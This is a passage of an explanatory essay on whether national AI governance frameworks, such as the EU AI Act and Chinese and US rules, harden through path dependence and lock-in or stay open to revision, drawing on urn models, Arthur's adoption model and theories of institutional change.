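# When National AI Governance Frameworks Become Hard to Change

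## What it means for a national AI framework to be path-dependent

A national AI governance framework is the set of laws, executive orders, agencies, technical standards and official guidance that a state uses to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most of these frameworks are young. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and several large states, including the United States, have no general AI statute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of seven countries and the EU. It treats each framework as a portfolio instead of one prominent law, because a binding statute and a voluntary guideline can address the same problem but create quite different duties. A government can rewrite one part of its portfolio and leave the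 rest unchanged.

A government that thinks its first AI rules were wrong often faces few formal barriers to changing them. A parliament can repeal a law it passed, and a president can revoke a predecessor's order. The obstacles are mostly practical. Firms have hired compliance staff and designed products around the rules, regulators have trained inspectors, and courts have begun to interpret the text. The switching cost is what all of them would have to spend or write off to move to a different rule. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that people have the most freedom of choice when a technology is new, and lose it as equipment, investment and habit become tied to the first commitments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) gives that argument as the reason for studying the earliest US hearings on AI oversight.

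Social scientists call this kind of hardening path dependence, a process in which early events change which later outcomes are likely, through effects that build on themselves. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that the term had become "a trendy way to say that history matters". Much of the confusion about AI rules comes from using it for three different situations.

### Persistence, path dependence and lock-in

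A rule persists if it is still in place, whatever the reason. A requirement that hospitals test diagnostic software before using it might last thirty years because each new health minister reconsiders it from scratch and would choose it again. Present conditions are enough to explain such a rule, and its history adds little.

A rule is path-dependent if it exists because of early events, and a different start would probably have led to a different rule. *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, illustrates this with railway track. The engineer George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways where he had worked near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly preferred a broader gauge, but more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's. It has lasted longer than all of the original track and rolling stock because rails and wheels wear out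 at different times, so each replacement has to fit what remains, and because a new line benefits from matching its neighbours. Legal definitions can work in much the same way. If ten laws borrow their definition of "AI system" from an earlier one, a legislature that rewrites them one at a time has a reason to keep the old wording each time, so that the law it is rewriting still matches the others.

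Lock-in is the strong case of path dependence, in which a rule stays in place despite a better alternative because those able to change it are unwilling to bear the burden of leaving it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar distinction for early AI governance decisions, using path dependence to describe trajectories that early choices steer and lock-in to describe choices that are hard to reverse.

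Economists have long disputed whether path dependence can keep people stuck with a worse option when a better one is available. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose critique Puffert recounts, argued that if switching costs more than it gains, staying put is efficient and there is no failure to correct. If switching gains more than it costs, they argued, somebody can profit from organising it, so the bad outcome should not last. Only an inefficiency that people could remedy but do not would be a problem for standard economics, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that anyone had found one. Puffert and Paul David, who had made the typewriter keyboard the best-known example of path dependence, replied that the interesting cases involve people who could not foresee the payoffs and so could be locked in before anyone knew which path was better.

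That reply is somewhat persuasive for AI rules, because legislators write them for systems whose abilities and uses are still changing. The original critique is also weaker for governments than for markets. In a market, whoever would gain from a switch can often pay the others to switch too. A minister who reopens a statute takes the political damage now, while the benefits may go to a successor or to people who never notice them.

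Claims of persistence, path dependence and lock-in need different evidence. Reading the statute book is enough to establish persistence. Establishing path dependence requires judging whether the government would adopt the same rule today if it were starting from nothing. Establishing lock-in requires that judgement, plus an estimate of the switching cost and some idea of who would bear it.

### The Pólya urn

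The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is the standard illustration of a small early advantage growing into a lasting one. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

The first draw is a coin toss. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After two reds it is 3/4. In general, after *k* draws of one colour and none of the other, the urn holds *k* + 1 balls of that colour out of *k* + 2, so the next draw matches with probability

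(*k* + 1) / (*k* + 2).

After five matching draws, the chance that the sixth also matches is 6/7, or about 86%. Such a run is not unusual, since the chance that the first five draws all match is 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/3.

*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the theorem that the share of red balls converges to a random limit, which before the first draw is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Applying the theorem to an urn already under way shows how much the early draws matter. If the first draw is red, the chance that red holds the majority in the long run is 3/4. If the first five draws are all red, it is 63/64. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

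Page retells the urn process as a society adding institutions one by one, each either market-based or bureaucratic. A legislature adding AI rules, each either general or confined to one sector, could be described the same way. After five red draws in a row, the next draw still has a one-in-seven chance of being blue, and blue balls will keep coming up however long the process runs. The early draws change the odds but don't rule out either colour, so the urn shows path dependence without lock-in.

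The urn model also captures less of history than people tend to assume, because the order of draws doesn't affect the urn's contents. Three reds followed by a blue leave the urn exactly as a blue followed by three reds would. Page therefore calls the process "phat-dependent", and reserves "path-dependent" for processes in which the order of events can matter. The urn is still path-dependent under the looser definition used here, since early events change the later odds. But an argument that the *sequence* of AI laws matters needs a mechanism that the urn model doesn't contain.

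The result is also fragile, because steady opposition, even if weak, can eventually undo a head start. Pemantle notes that if each draw adds a thousand balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the share of each colour still tends to one half regardless of the early draws, although this would take an extremely long time. Page describes a political counterpart, in which a win for one constituency can lead its opponents to mobilize more strongly for the next round.

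### Arthur's adoption model

The model of true lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he described two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. The idea met resistance. Publication took six years and 14 rewrites, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the first version as a working paper.

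That working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the model in full. Two kinds of adopter arrive in equal numbers and in random order. One kind naturally prefers technology A and the other prefers B. Each adopter picks whichever technology offers the higher return at that moment and keeps it. In Puffert's numerical version, an adopter initially gets a return of 10 from the preferred technology and 8 from the other, and every ten adoptions of a technology raise its return by 1 for everyone.

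At first, people follow their tastes, and the lead of A over B drifts up and down at random. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its extra payoff outweighs the natural preference of those who like B, so they choose A too and the lead keeps growing. The same happens with B if it gets that far ahead. Arthur showed that, with probability one, one technology eventually gets far enough ahead that every later adopter chooses it. With Puffert's numbers, this takes 441 adopters on average, the square of the 21-step lead that triggers it. An observer who knows everyone's preferences still cannot tell which technology will win. A small subsidy can affect the outcome only before one technology reaches that lead.

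The option that wins need not be the better one. In another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, option A has a payoff of 10 at the start and 19 after ninety adoptions, while option B's payoff would rise from 4 to 31 over the same number of adoptions. Each new adopter compares the current payoffs and picks A, so B is never adopted.

The two models need different conditions. For the urn, the chance of each option must equal its current share, and a draw must not add anything to the other side. Arthur's result needs more:

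- the payoff to both technologies keeps rising with adoption and does not level off;
- each adopter chooses once, looking only at past adoptions;
- nobody owns or promotes either technology;
- the supply of adopters is practically endless.

Arthur found that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption run out at some point. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that if somebody owns B, the owner can sell it below cost until it catches up.

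In urns of this type, an exact mathematical condition determines whether the colours share the draws or one monopolises them. Let a colour with *n* balls have weight *W*(*n*), and let its chance of being drawn be proportional to that weight. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) states that only one colour comes up infinitely often if the sum 1/*W*(1) + 1/*W*(2) + 1/*W*(3) + … is finite. In Pólya's urn the weight is *n* itself, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so both colours keep appearing. With a weight of *n*², the sum is finite and one colour eventually takes every draw. Evidence of positive feedback, in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely, is therefore not enough to establish lock-in. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) makes the same point about models of social influence.

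In Arthur's model, adopters choose separately, and nobody can move them all together. He gives the example of an island where drivers settle by chance on one side of the road, after which small inducements to individual drivers achieve nothing and policy has to find other means. A statute can do this by requiring everyone to switch sides on the same morning. Arthur's model therefore seems a better fit for firms choosing a compliance standard, or countries choosing whose AI law to copy, than for a legislature revising its own text. For the legislature, lock-in has to come from the burden of changing the law and from who bears it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argued that politics has its own reinforcing effects, which give lasting influence to critical junctures, the short periods in which several outcomes are possible.

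Path dependence can also have causes other than reinforcement. Page proves that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter in the long run, and points to constraints as a neglected alternative. He gives the example of American health insurance. Wage controls during the Second World War stopped firms from raising pay but let them offer benefits, so employers began to provide health cover. The health system that developed catered to firms and made individual plans harder to sustain. A small AI regulator could face a similar constraint if it has the staff to run one licensing scheme but no budget to build a second.

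### Settings, instruments, goals and enforcers

Whether a framework has hardened depends on which part of it one looks at. In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, Peter Hall (1993) divided policy into three levels. The goal is the purpose a policy serves, such as relieving the financial problems of the elderly. The instrument is the technique used to achieve it, such as an old-age pension. The setting is the instrument's precise level, such as the amount of the pension.

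Hall tested the scheme on British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. Governments constantly adjusted settings such as the minimum lending rate, often in the annual budget. They occasionally replaced instruments, introducing a new system of monetary control in 1971 and cash limits on public spending in 1976. The goals changed radically once, when Britain moved from Keynesian to monetarist management of the economy. Hall called these first, second and third order change. He found that the first two do not automatically lead to the third, so a government can adjust settings for decades without coming closer to changing its goals.

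In an AI framework, the settings are dates, thresholds and the size of fines. The instruments are types of rule, such as bans, licences, disclosure duties and voluntary codes. The goals might be protecting fundamental rights, keeping control of public information, or leading the world in AI. Hall's third order change alters all three levels at once, but recording each level separately is safer because a government can announce a new goal and keep the old instruments.

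Who enforces the framework belongs as a fourth item alongside Hall's three. Hall did not make it a separate level, though he expected a change of goals to follow a shift in who holds authority over the policy, including both the experts whom politicians trust and the offices that decide. Enforcement deserves its own entry because a legislature can reassign it without changing the text of the obligations. A data protection authority and a ministry of industry may interpret the same duty to assess risks differently. From here on, a change to an AI framework means a change in at least one of these four items.

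A hypothetical example shows why the scale is needed. A country requires every firm that sells AI hiring software to get a yearly certificate from a private auditor confirming that the software does not discriminate. Two years later, after small firms complain, parliament amends the law.

| Item | Original rule | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | From 2027, firms with 50 or more staff, certificate every year | From 2029, firms with 250 or more staff, certificate every two years |
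| Instrument | Certificate from a private auditor before sale | Same |
| Goal | Prevent discrimination in hiring | Same |
| Enforcer | Labour inspectorate | Same |

Meanwhile, officials have come to believe that having the inspectorate test software already in use would catch more discrimination and save 20 million a year. Switching would have a one-time cost of 150 million for laboratories, retraining, rewritten contracts and compensation to the auditors. Over ten years, the savings would total 200 million, more than the cost. But the minister faces an election in four years, when the savings would total only 80 million, and so leaves the auditors in place.

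The rule is locked in even though Parliament amended it, because the amendment changed its settings but kept its instrument, private audits. The amendment may have helped the audits survive by satisfying small firms that would otherwise have pressed for repeal. If switching cost 50 million, the minister would switch, and the audit system would have been path-dependent without being locked in. If private audits were still the best method available, their survival would be ordinary persistence.

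### The three frameworks in outline

The European Union's framework centres on a single statute, the AI Act. It bans certain practices, places duties on providers of high-risk systems, and sets separate obligations for general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, such as large language models). The duties apply in stages, and a 2026 regulation has already rescheduled several of those on high-risk systems. The Commission, its AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the system cannot work as intended until its technical standards are completed.

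China has built its framework from a series of targeted rules. Regulators issued provisions on "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic or altered media, in 2022 and measures on generative AI in 2023. Rules on labelling synthetic content took effect in September 2025, and amendments adding AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law followed in January 2026. These rules rely on older laws about data, platforms and online content. As of mid-August 2026, China had no general AI law.

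The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute either. Presidents direct policy through executive orders, agencies use their existing powers under other laws, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI safety and issued one that prioritized American leadership and removing barriers. Many of the binding rules for particular uses of AI come from state laws, which a president cannot repeal by executive order.

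## The view that early choices harden within a few years

On one view, governments have only a few years to reshape their AI frameworks easily. After that, agencies, firms and courts will have adapted so thoroughly to the first rules that only small changes will be practical. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, expects something similar in Europe. EU legislators quickly reworked the draft AI Act after generative AI became popular in late 2022, but Schiff thinks major updates will probably be harder now that the Act is law.

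The best theoretical support for this view comes from Pierson (2000), who argued that positive feedback should be at least as common in politics as in markets, and often harder to reverse.

### Why politics is more prone to feedback than markets

In Pierson's example, an employee with a bad boss can look for another job, and an inventor with a better product needs only financing to start selling it. People who dislike a law can rarely opt out of it, and changing it takes many people acting together, each of whom would prefer that others did the work. Campaigns are therefore hard to start, and people join when they expect others to join.

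Groups that get past this stage tend to last. Pierson cites research by Theda Skocpol on American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population. Nineteen of the 40 founded before 1900 stayed above 1% for at least five decades. A professional body for AI auditors would be much smaller, but it might last for similar reasons. Its members would want to keep the rules that gave them work.

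Political mistakes are also harder to spot. A firm with a bad product sees its sales fall, but a legislature has no comparable measure of how well its AI law works. If hiring software keeps discriminating, the law may be too weak, badly enforced or aimed at the wrong systems. Officeholders can also use their authority to increase their own power, which Pierson counts as a separate source of feedback. For example, a ministry in charge of AI might draft the next AI law to give itself the new powers.

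Finally, politicians often make rules hard to overturn in order to bind their successors. Pierson's examples are the unanimity requirements in the EU and the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution. This part of the argument is weaker for AI, because the EU can amend the AI Act with a qualified majority of member states and a majority in the European Parliament, and a US president can revoke an executive order alone.

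### Four sources of feedback in AI regulation

Pierson took from Arthur four conditions under which a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Following the economic historian Douglass North, he applied them to institutions.

Large set-up costs give people a reason to stay with what they have built. A new AI agency has to hire engineers, equip laboratories and write procedures before its first inspection. Firms have to list their AI systems and create a process for documenting them. Pierson warns against calling these sunk costs, because economists use that term for past spending that people should ignore. Past spending matters here because what it bought remains useful under the old rule, while a new rule would require spending again.

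Suppose a firm could comply with rule A for 2 million in set-up costs and 0.5 million a year, or with rule B for 1.5 million and 0.4 million a year. Before spending anything, the firm prefers B, which is cheaper on both counts. Once it has paid the set-up cost of A, switching to B means spending 1.5 million to save 0.1 million a year. Recovering that money would take 15 years, so the firm now has a reason to oppose B, even though it would have lobbied for B at the start.

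Early choices also harden as people learn to work with them. Compliance staff find out which documents inspectors ask for, and inspectors find out where firms tend to go wrong. Schiff describes a case from bias auditing. Early rules, such as New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools, focused on bias because auditors can measure it. Audit firms and their clients then focused on bias too, and some of this work is now done with subscription software. If the city later wanted to regulate how hiring software affects job quality, it would find fewer people who knew how to test for that.

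Coordination effects arise when a practice becomes more useful as others adopt it. If a supplier's customers, insurers and auditors all use the same template for documenting an AI system, the supplier gains little from using a better one alone. Shared definitions work similarly. The EU drew on the definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If a state abandons a shared definition, firms have to check their products against two. The spread of EU rules abroad, known as the Brussels effect, could give states more reason to keep shared definitions.

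The last source is adaptive expectations, where people act on what they expect others to do and so help bring it about. Firms that expect a rule to stay will hire permanent staff, sign long contracts with auditors and design their next product around it, which makes the rule more expensive to change. Companies have also repeatedly asked legislators for clear and consistent definitions, according to Schiff, which adds to the pressure to settle them early.

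North thought the effect was strongest where many institutions had grown to fit each other. An AI standard that might be easy to replace by itself is much harder to replace once a statute refers to it, insurers ask for it and universities teach it.

### Critical junctures and how to measure them

Positive feedback explains why a choice lasts, but not when people were free to choose differently. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect a particular outcome than before or afterwards.

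They think political scientists have borrowed too much from economic models in which small accidents add up. In one such model, Arthur's island, drivers settle on a side of the road by chance. In Paris, by contrast, officials introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread it across much of Europe. By their reasoning, researchers looking for the junctures in AI policy should examine what ministers, commissioners and legislators decided, and which other options they seriously considered.

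A juncture for one institution is not necessarily a juncture for another. The arrival of popular chatbots in late 2022 may have been one for rules on general-purpose AI models but not for rules on hiring software. A juncture also does not have to end in change. If a parliament comes close to replacing its AI regulator but keeps it, that is still a juncture, and leaving such cases out would bias any comparison.

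Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures of how critical a juncture was. The probability jump is how much more likely the outcome became, with extra weight if it ended up close to certain. The temporal leverage is how long the effects lasted compared with the juncture itself. They suggest one way of combining the two:

(*P*₂ − *P*₁) / (1 − ln *P*₂) × ln(*T*₂ / *T*₁)

Here *P*₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*₂ is its probability afterwards. *T*₁ is the length of the juncture, and *T*₂ is the time from its end to the outcome.

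Suppose a country negotiates its AI law for three years, and the chance that it will be using private audits thirty years later rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The score is 0.33 × 2.30, or about 0.76. If the chance had risen from 0.9 to 0.95, the score would be about 0.11. If the outcome came only two years after the negotiations, the logarithm would be negative and the negotiations would not count as a critical juncture for that outcome.

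Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as an aid to thinking and don't expect historians to calculate scores, but it still exposes a problem for claims about AI. The AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and it has been in force for less than two and a half years. Anyone who calls the negotiations over the Act a critical juncture is therefore predicting that their effects will last into the 2030s and beyond.

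### The same premise, opposite advice

People who think early choices harden agree that those choices matter a great deal, but disagree about what to do. Their dispute follows a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (Collingridge, quoted in Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*).

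Eguiluz and colleagues conclude that governments should adopt good rules early. They present the AI Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma because it combines early duties with ways of learning, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test systems under official supervision. They add that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also wants stronger safeguards now, and says today's governance choices will determine whether AI helps people flourish or adds to existential risks.

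Others fear that governments will make early mistakes permanent. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that prescriptive mandates risk "freezing early assumptions into law" and limiting experimentation, though they also recognise the danger of waiting. Industry groups made a related complaint about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in a 2024 letter that Schiff quotes. They objected that premature legislation would rely on standards that were "overbroad, vague, and impractical". Vice President J.D. Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", a remark that Abiri cites to dispute its reasoning. Vance was more worried about the industry than about laws becoming permanent, but a harmful rule is a bigger threat to the industry if it can't be repealed.

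The two camps worry about different things hardening. Collingridge wrote about technology, such as a biased scoring system that welfare offices come to depend on, while Carvão and colleagues worry about the law, such as a mandatory test that no longer measures anything useful. Both can happen at once. But if laws stay easy to revise, early regulation is less risky because its mistakes can be corrected. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on the law hardening quickly.

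The historical examples in Eguiluz and colleagues are better evidence for strict regulation than for early regulation. They cite the tightening of US drug trial rules after thalidomide had caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, and the 1958 act that created the Federal Aviation Administration. They put the risk of a fatal crash at about 1 in 25,000 per flight in the US and Canada in 1959, and about 1 in 29 million in the US and EU in recent years. Both industries were decades old when these reforms came, so governments could still change the rules late, although in the case of thalidomide they did so only after terrible harm.

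### Would those who gain from a switch bring it about?

The main objection to the argument comes from economics. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm, such as a lifelong habit of parting one's hair on the left. In the second, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people failed to take a better option that was known and feasible. Only the third is an avoidable failure, and they consider it rare because its losses give people a reason to organise a switch.

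In a market, investors can fund a product that loses money for years because they will own the later profits. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for one. Elected politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security. Stockman saw no point in spending political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

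The objection still partly applies, because interest groups can have longer horizons than politicians and can offer them money or votes today. Pierson doubted that this works as well as capital markets do, and it probably works much better for some groups than for others. Carvão and colleagues cite George Stigler's theory that firms with concentrated stakes have more reason to influence regulation than consumers, whose interests are spread thinly. A few large AI developers that would each save millions under a lighter rule have a strong reason to organise a switch to it. Job applicants whom a biased system rejects may never find out why, so a rule that would help them could lack an organised backer even if it were worth more in total.

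Rules that fail scattered individuals are therefore more likely to become locked in than rules that burden large firms. However, a large firm that has already paid for compliance may defend a burdensome rule that keeps smaller competitors out.

Governments can also order everyone to switch at once, as a statute could on Arthur's island. Pierson mentions Britain's move to the metric system, but considers it a modest case because switching costs were fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together. Replacing a shared documentation template might be similar, but replacing a trained inspectorate would involve higher switching costs.

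There is little evidence on how often legislatures get stuck with early choices. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, but that less was known about other settings. In their 1995 paper, they accept that the costs of institutional change can sometimes prevent adjustment even after experience has revealed a better option. They call this second-degree path dependence and do not regard it as inefficient, but it is still a serious obstacle for a government that may want to change its AI law in ten years.

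### Duties that do not yet apply

The argument's main weakness when applied to AI is that feedback starts only after people have acted on a rule. The firm in the earlier example opposes rule B only after it has paid the 2 million to set up compliance with rule A. If the legislature postpones rule A before then, the firm still prefers B. Many of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet, and the EU has postponed several of them, so much of the spending that would make firms defend the Act has probably not happened yet.

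Some firms prepare for a rule in advance, but a postponement leaves them worse off than competitors that waited, and more firms may wait next time. Expectations of change can then reinforce themselves, because firms that expect a rule to change invest less in complying with it, and the low investment keeps the rule easy to change. Schiff forecasts that the AI Act will be harder to update, but does not estimate what firms have spent on complying with it. The argument for hardening is stronger for duties already in force, such as China's labelling rules for synthetic content.

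Pierson's theory also doesn't specify how quickly early choices harden. His examples, such as European party systems and century-old associations, developed over decades. The claim that AI rules will harden within a few years therefore needs separate evidence.

### What the view predicts

If this view is right, once duties begin to apply, governments will change the settings of their AI frameworks but not the instruments, goals or enforcers. Even changes to settings should become less frequent each year, as more firms and officials adapt to the existing ones.

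The few years should be counted from when a duty begins to apply, because little feedback can build up before then. Defenders of the view can therefore fairly argue that the EU's postponements do not count against it, but they cannot then claim that the postponed duties have already hardened.

The predicted yearly decline is the riskier part of the view. Hall's British case showed that a framework can keep its instruments for years while their settings change. A lack of legislative change would not be enough to confirm the view either, since legislators may be content with the rule. Serious attempts to replace an instrument would be better evidence if they failed because switching cost too much. It would count against the view if governments replaced instruments several years after the duties took effect, without a crisis forcing them to.

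## The view that frameworks stay open to revision

The opposing view is that AI frameworks will keep changing long after their duties take effect, because most institutions do. The British Labour Party wanted to abolish the House of Lords, an unelected chamber of mostly hereditary aristocrats, when the party began in 1900. The chamber survived, but a Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative government added members with lifetime seats in 1958, and a later Labour government removed most of the hereditary members. Mahoney and Thelen (2012), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, use this history to show that slow, piecemeal changes can matter as much as sudden ones.

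Anyone waiting for abolition would have missed all of this. In the introduction to their 2005 book on rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen complained that researchers tend to understate change or treat all of it as minor adjustment that keeps the old system running.

### Four forms of gradual change

Building on that book, Mahoney and Thelen describe four ways institutions change. In layering, legislators leave the old rules in place and add new ones on top of or alongside them. In drift, the text stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances change. In conversion, the text also stays the same, but people put it to a new use. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones.

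Which form is most likely depends on how many actors can block a change and how much discretion enforcers have in interpreting the rule.

| Form | AI example | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | China adds AI provisions to its existing Cybersecurity Law | Strong power to block change, little discretion |
| Drift | A computing-power threshold stays the same while developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing | Strong power to block change, much discretion |
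| Conversion | An industry ministry uses a register of risky AI systems, created to protect the public, to choose which firms to subsidise | Weak power to block change, much discretion |
| Displacement | Donald Trump revokes Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety and issues a different one | Weak power to block change, little discretion |

Where many actors have a veto, a rule's opponents can rarely repeal it. They can't easily convert it either, because the same actors can object to a new interpretation. But a veto over the old rule does not always stop people from adding to it. Social democrats in Europe saved public pensions from conservatives who wanted to dismantle them, but could not block new voluntary private pensions, which conservatives hope will eventually draw support away from the public scheme. Drift is even harder to veto, because a rule's supporters have to act to prevent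 it.

The discretion of officials and courts can make a large difference even when a law's text is weak. The US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 with deliberately limited powers. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts interpreted the law broadly. According to Mahoney and Thelen, the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Discretion can also weaken a rule. American workplace safety has varied greatly between presidents under the same laws, depending on how vigorously the safety agency enforced them.

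The scheme doesn't fit the US minimum wage, which Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) use in *Drift and conversion* to illustrate drift. The wage loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. Inspectors have almost no discretion over the amount, so under the scheme drift should be unlikely. Hacker and colleagues instead relate drift to how much a rule's effects depend on its surroundings, whether its design encourages updates, and how easily opponents can block them.

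Their account suits numerical thresholds in AI law better. Under the AI Act, general-purpose models face extra duties if their training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, report that the computing used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. A threshold that only the largest models exceed could therefore soon cover many ordinary ones. More efficient training could also keep some very capable models below it. The Commission can update the number without a new statute, which makes drift less likely here than for the minimum wage.

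### Windows and bursts

Larger reforms tend to come when an issue suddenly gets attention. The political scientist John Kingdon called these moments policy windows. In his account, a window opens when officials see an urgent problem, a workable proposal already exists, and the political mood favours action. It usually closes quickly.

*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes such a window in American crime policy in the late 1960s. Riots had broken out in many cities. Press coverage of crime, public concern about it and the number of congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three trends then stopped moving together, and crime policy went back to the specialists. Baumgartner and colleagues cannot tell which of the three came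 first, since each increased the others.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain such bursts with their theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of small adjustments alternate with short periods of major change. A government can't give its full attention to every issue at once, so it leaves most of them to communities of officials, experts and lobbyists. A single interest that dominates one of these communities has what they call a policy monopoly, which usually relies on a simple, attractive public image. People once associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise. When opponents got them to associate it with danger and environmental damage, politicians who had stayed out of nuclear policy became involved, and the monopoly began to collapse. An AI framework built around national competitiveness could be similarly vulnerable after a serious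 accident.

Baumgartner and Jones use the term positive feedback for a burst of change, when one change sets off others that lead away from an existing path. Pierson defined the term in much the same way but applied it to steps along an existing path, to explain why the path hardens.

Their theory only partly supports the view that frameworks stay open to revision. They write that reforms made during a burst of public interest may be "locked in" by new institutions that outlast it. On this account, a framework is open to revision at irregular intervals and hard to change in between.

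The policy analyst Anton Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, dates the first window for AI safety policy to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He thinks it was too small for what safety advocates attempted. California's SB 1047 failed, and in fighting it, its opponents got to know each other and learned which arguments worked. Leicht would have put more effort into government AI safety institutes, which met less resistance and could build expertise and credibility before the next window. If he is right, people enter a new window with the allies, enemies and institutions they gained in the last one.

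Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, also forecast when the next window would open in the United States. He expected deadlock until the November 2026 midterms, mainly because Democrats in Congress could campaign on the issue and then get at least as good a law from the next Congress, with more of the credit. A window might then open shortly after the new Congress takes office in January 2027, since few lawmakers would still be content to do nothing. He expected it to close around late 2027, when the presidential primaries get under way. Candidates who want to campaign on AI have a reason to keep the dispute unresolved, and with thin majorities a few of them could block a bill.

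The forecast of deadlock has held up so far, since the United States still has no comprehensive AI statute. The window remains untested. Leicht also warns that the window may produce a poor law, because lawmakers would be under pressure to pass something rather than any particular proposal.

### The AI Act as an experiment

Windows of opportunity matter less if a law provides for its own revision. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance describes such an arrangement. Governments agree on broad goals, those who implement the rules choose their own methods, and everyone compares results and revises the rules based on them. The first version is provisional because nobody knows at the start which methods work best.

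Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, argues that the AI Act fits this description. He was mainly disputing the expectation that the Act would become a global standard, and thought the EU was likely to learn from other countries as well as influence them. His evidence comes from how the Act works:

- It has few concrete rules apart from its bans, a register of AI systems and some duties to inform the public. Otherwise, providers mostly have to assess, manage and document risks, with considerable freedom over how they do it.
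- Legislators added the provisions on general-purpose models to a draft that they had organised by level of risk. National authorities do most of the supervision of high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Crum thinks one of these strategies may eventually dominate the other.
- The Act leaves technical detail to others. European standards bodies write the standards for high-risk systems, and companies, academics and civil society groups help to draft codes of practice for general-purpose models. Both groups draw on experience outside Europe.
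- Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover for many violations, but usually only after a long exchange in which the provider can respond and fix the problem.

This is good evidence that the Act leaves room for revision, but much weaker evidence that anyone will use it. Crum was assessing the Act before most of its duties applied, and he concedes that legislators may not have intended to set up two competing strategies. Vague text can also result from a compromise between people who could not agree. Kolt and colleagues found that Chinese and American AI rules, like the AI Act, include ways to adapt. The US voluntary risk framework, for example, describes itself as a "living document". None of the frameworks they examined specifies what information should lead to a change, although Kolt and colleagues think this flexibility may be an advantage.

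It is also unclear how long vague rules stay vague. Mahoney and Thelen dispute the political scientist Jack Knight's assumption that ambiguity declines over time or disappears once people write the rules down. They argue that no text can anticipate every situation and that people with competing interests will keep exploiting the gaps. New AI capabilities should create many situations that the rules didn't anticipate. But a regulator that has published detailed guidance, and trained its inspectors to follow it, may have less freedom in practice than the statute allows.

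### The economic case for adaptable rules

Economists separately argue that rules should change as regulators learn more about a technology after it appears. Such rules may offer a way out of Collingridge's dilemma, because a government can regulate early without having to get everything right at the start.

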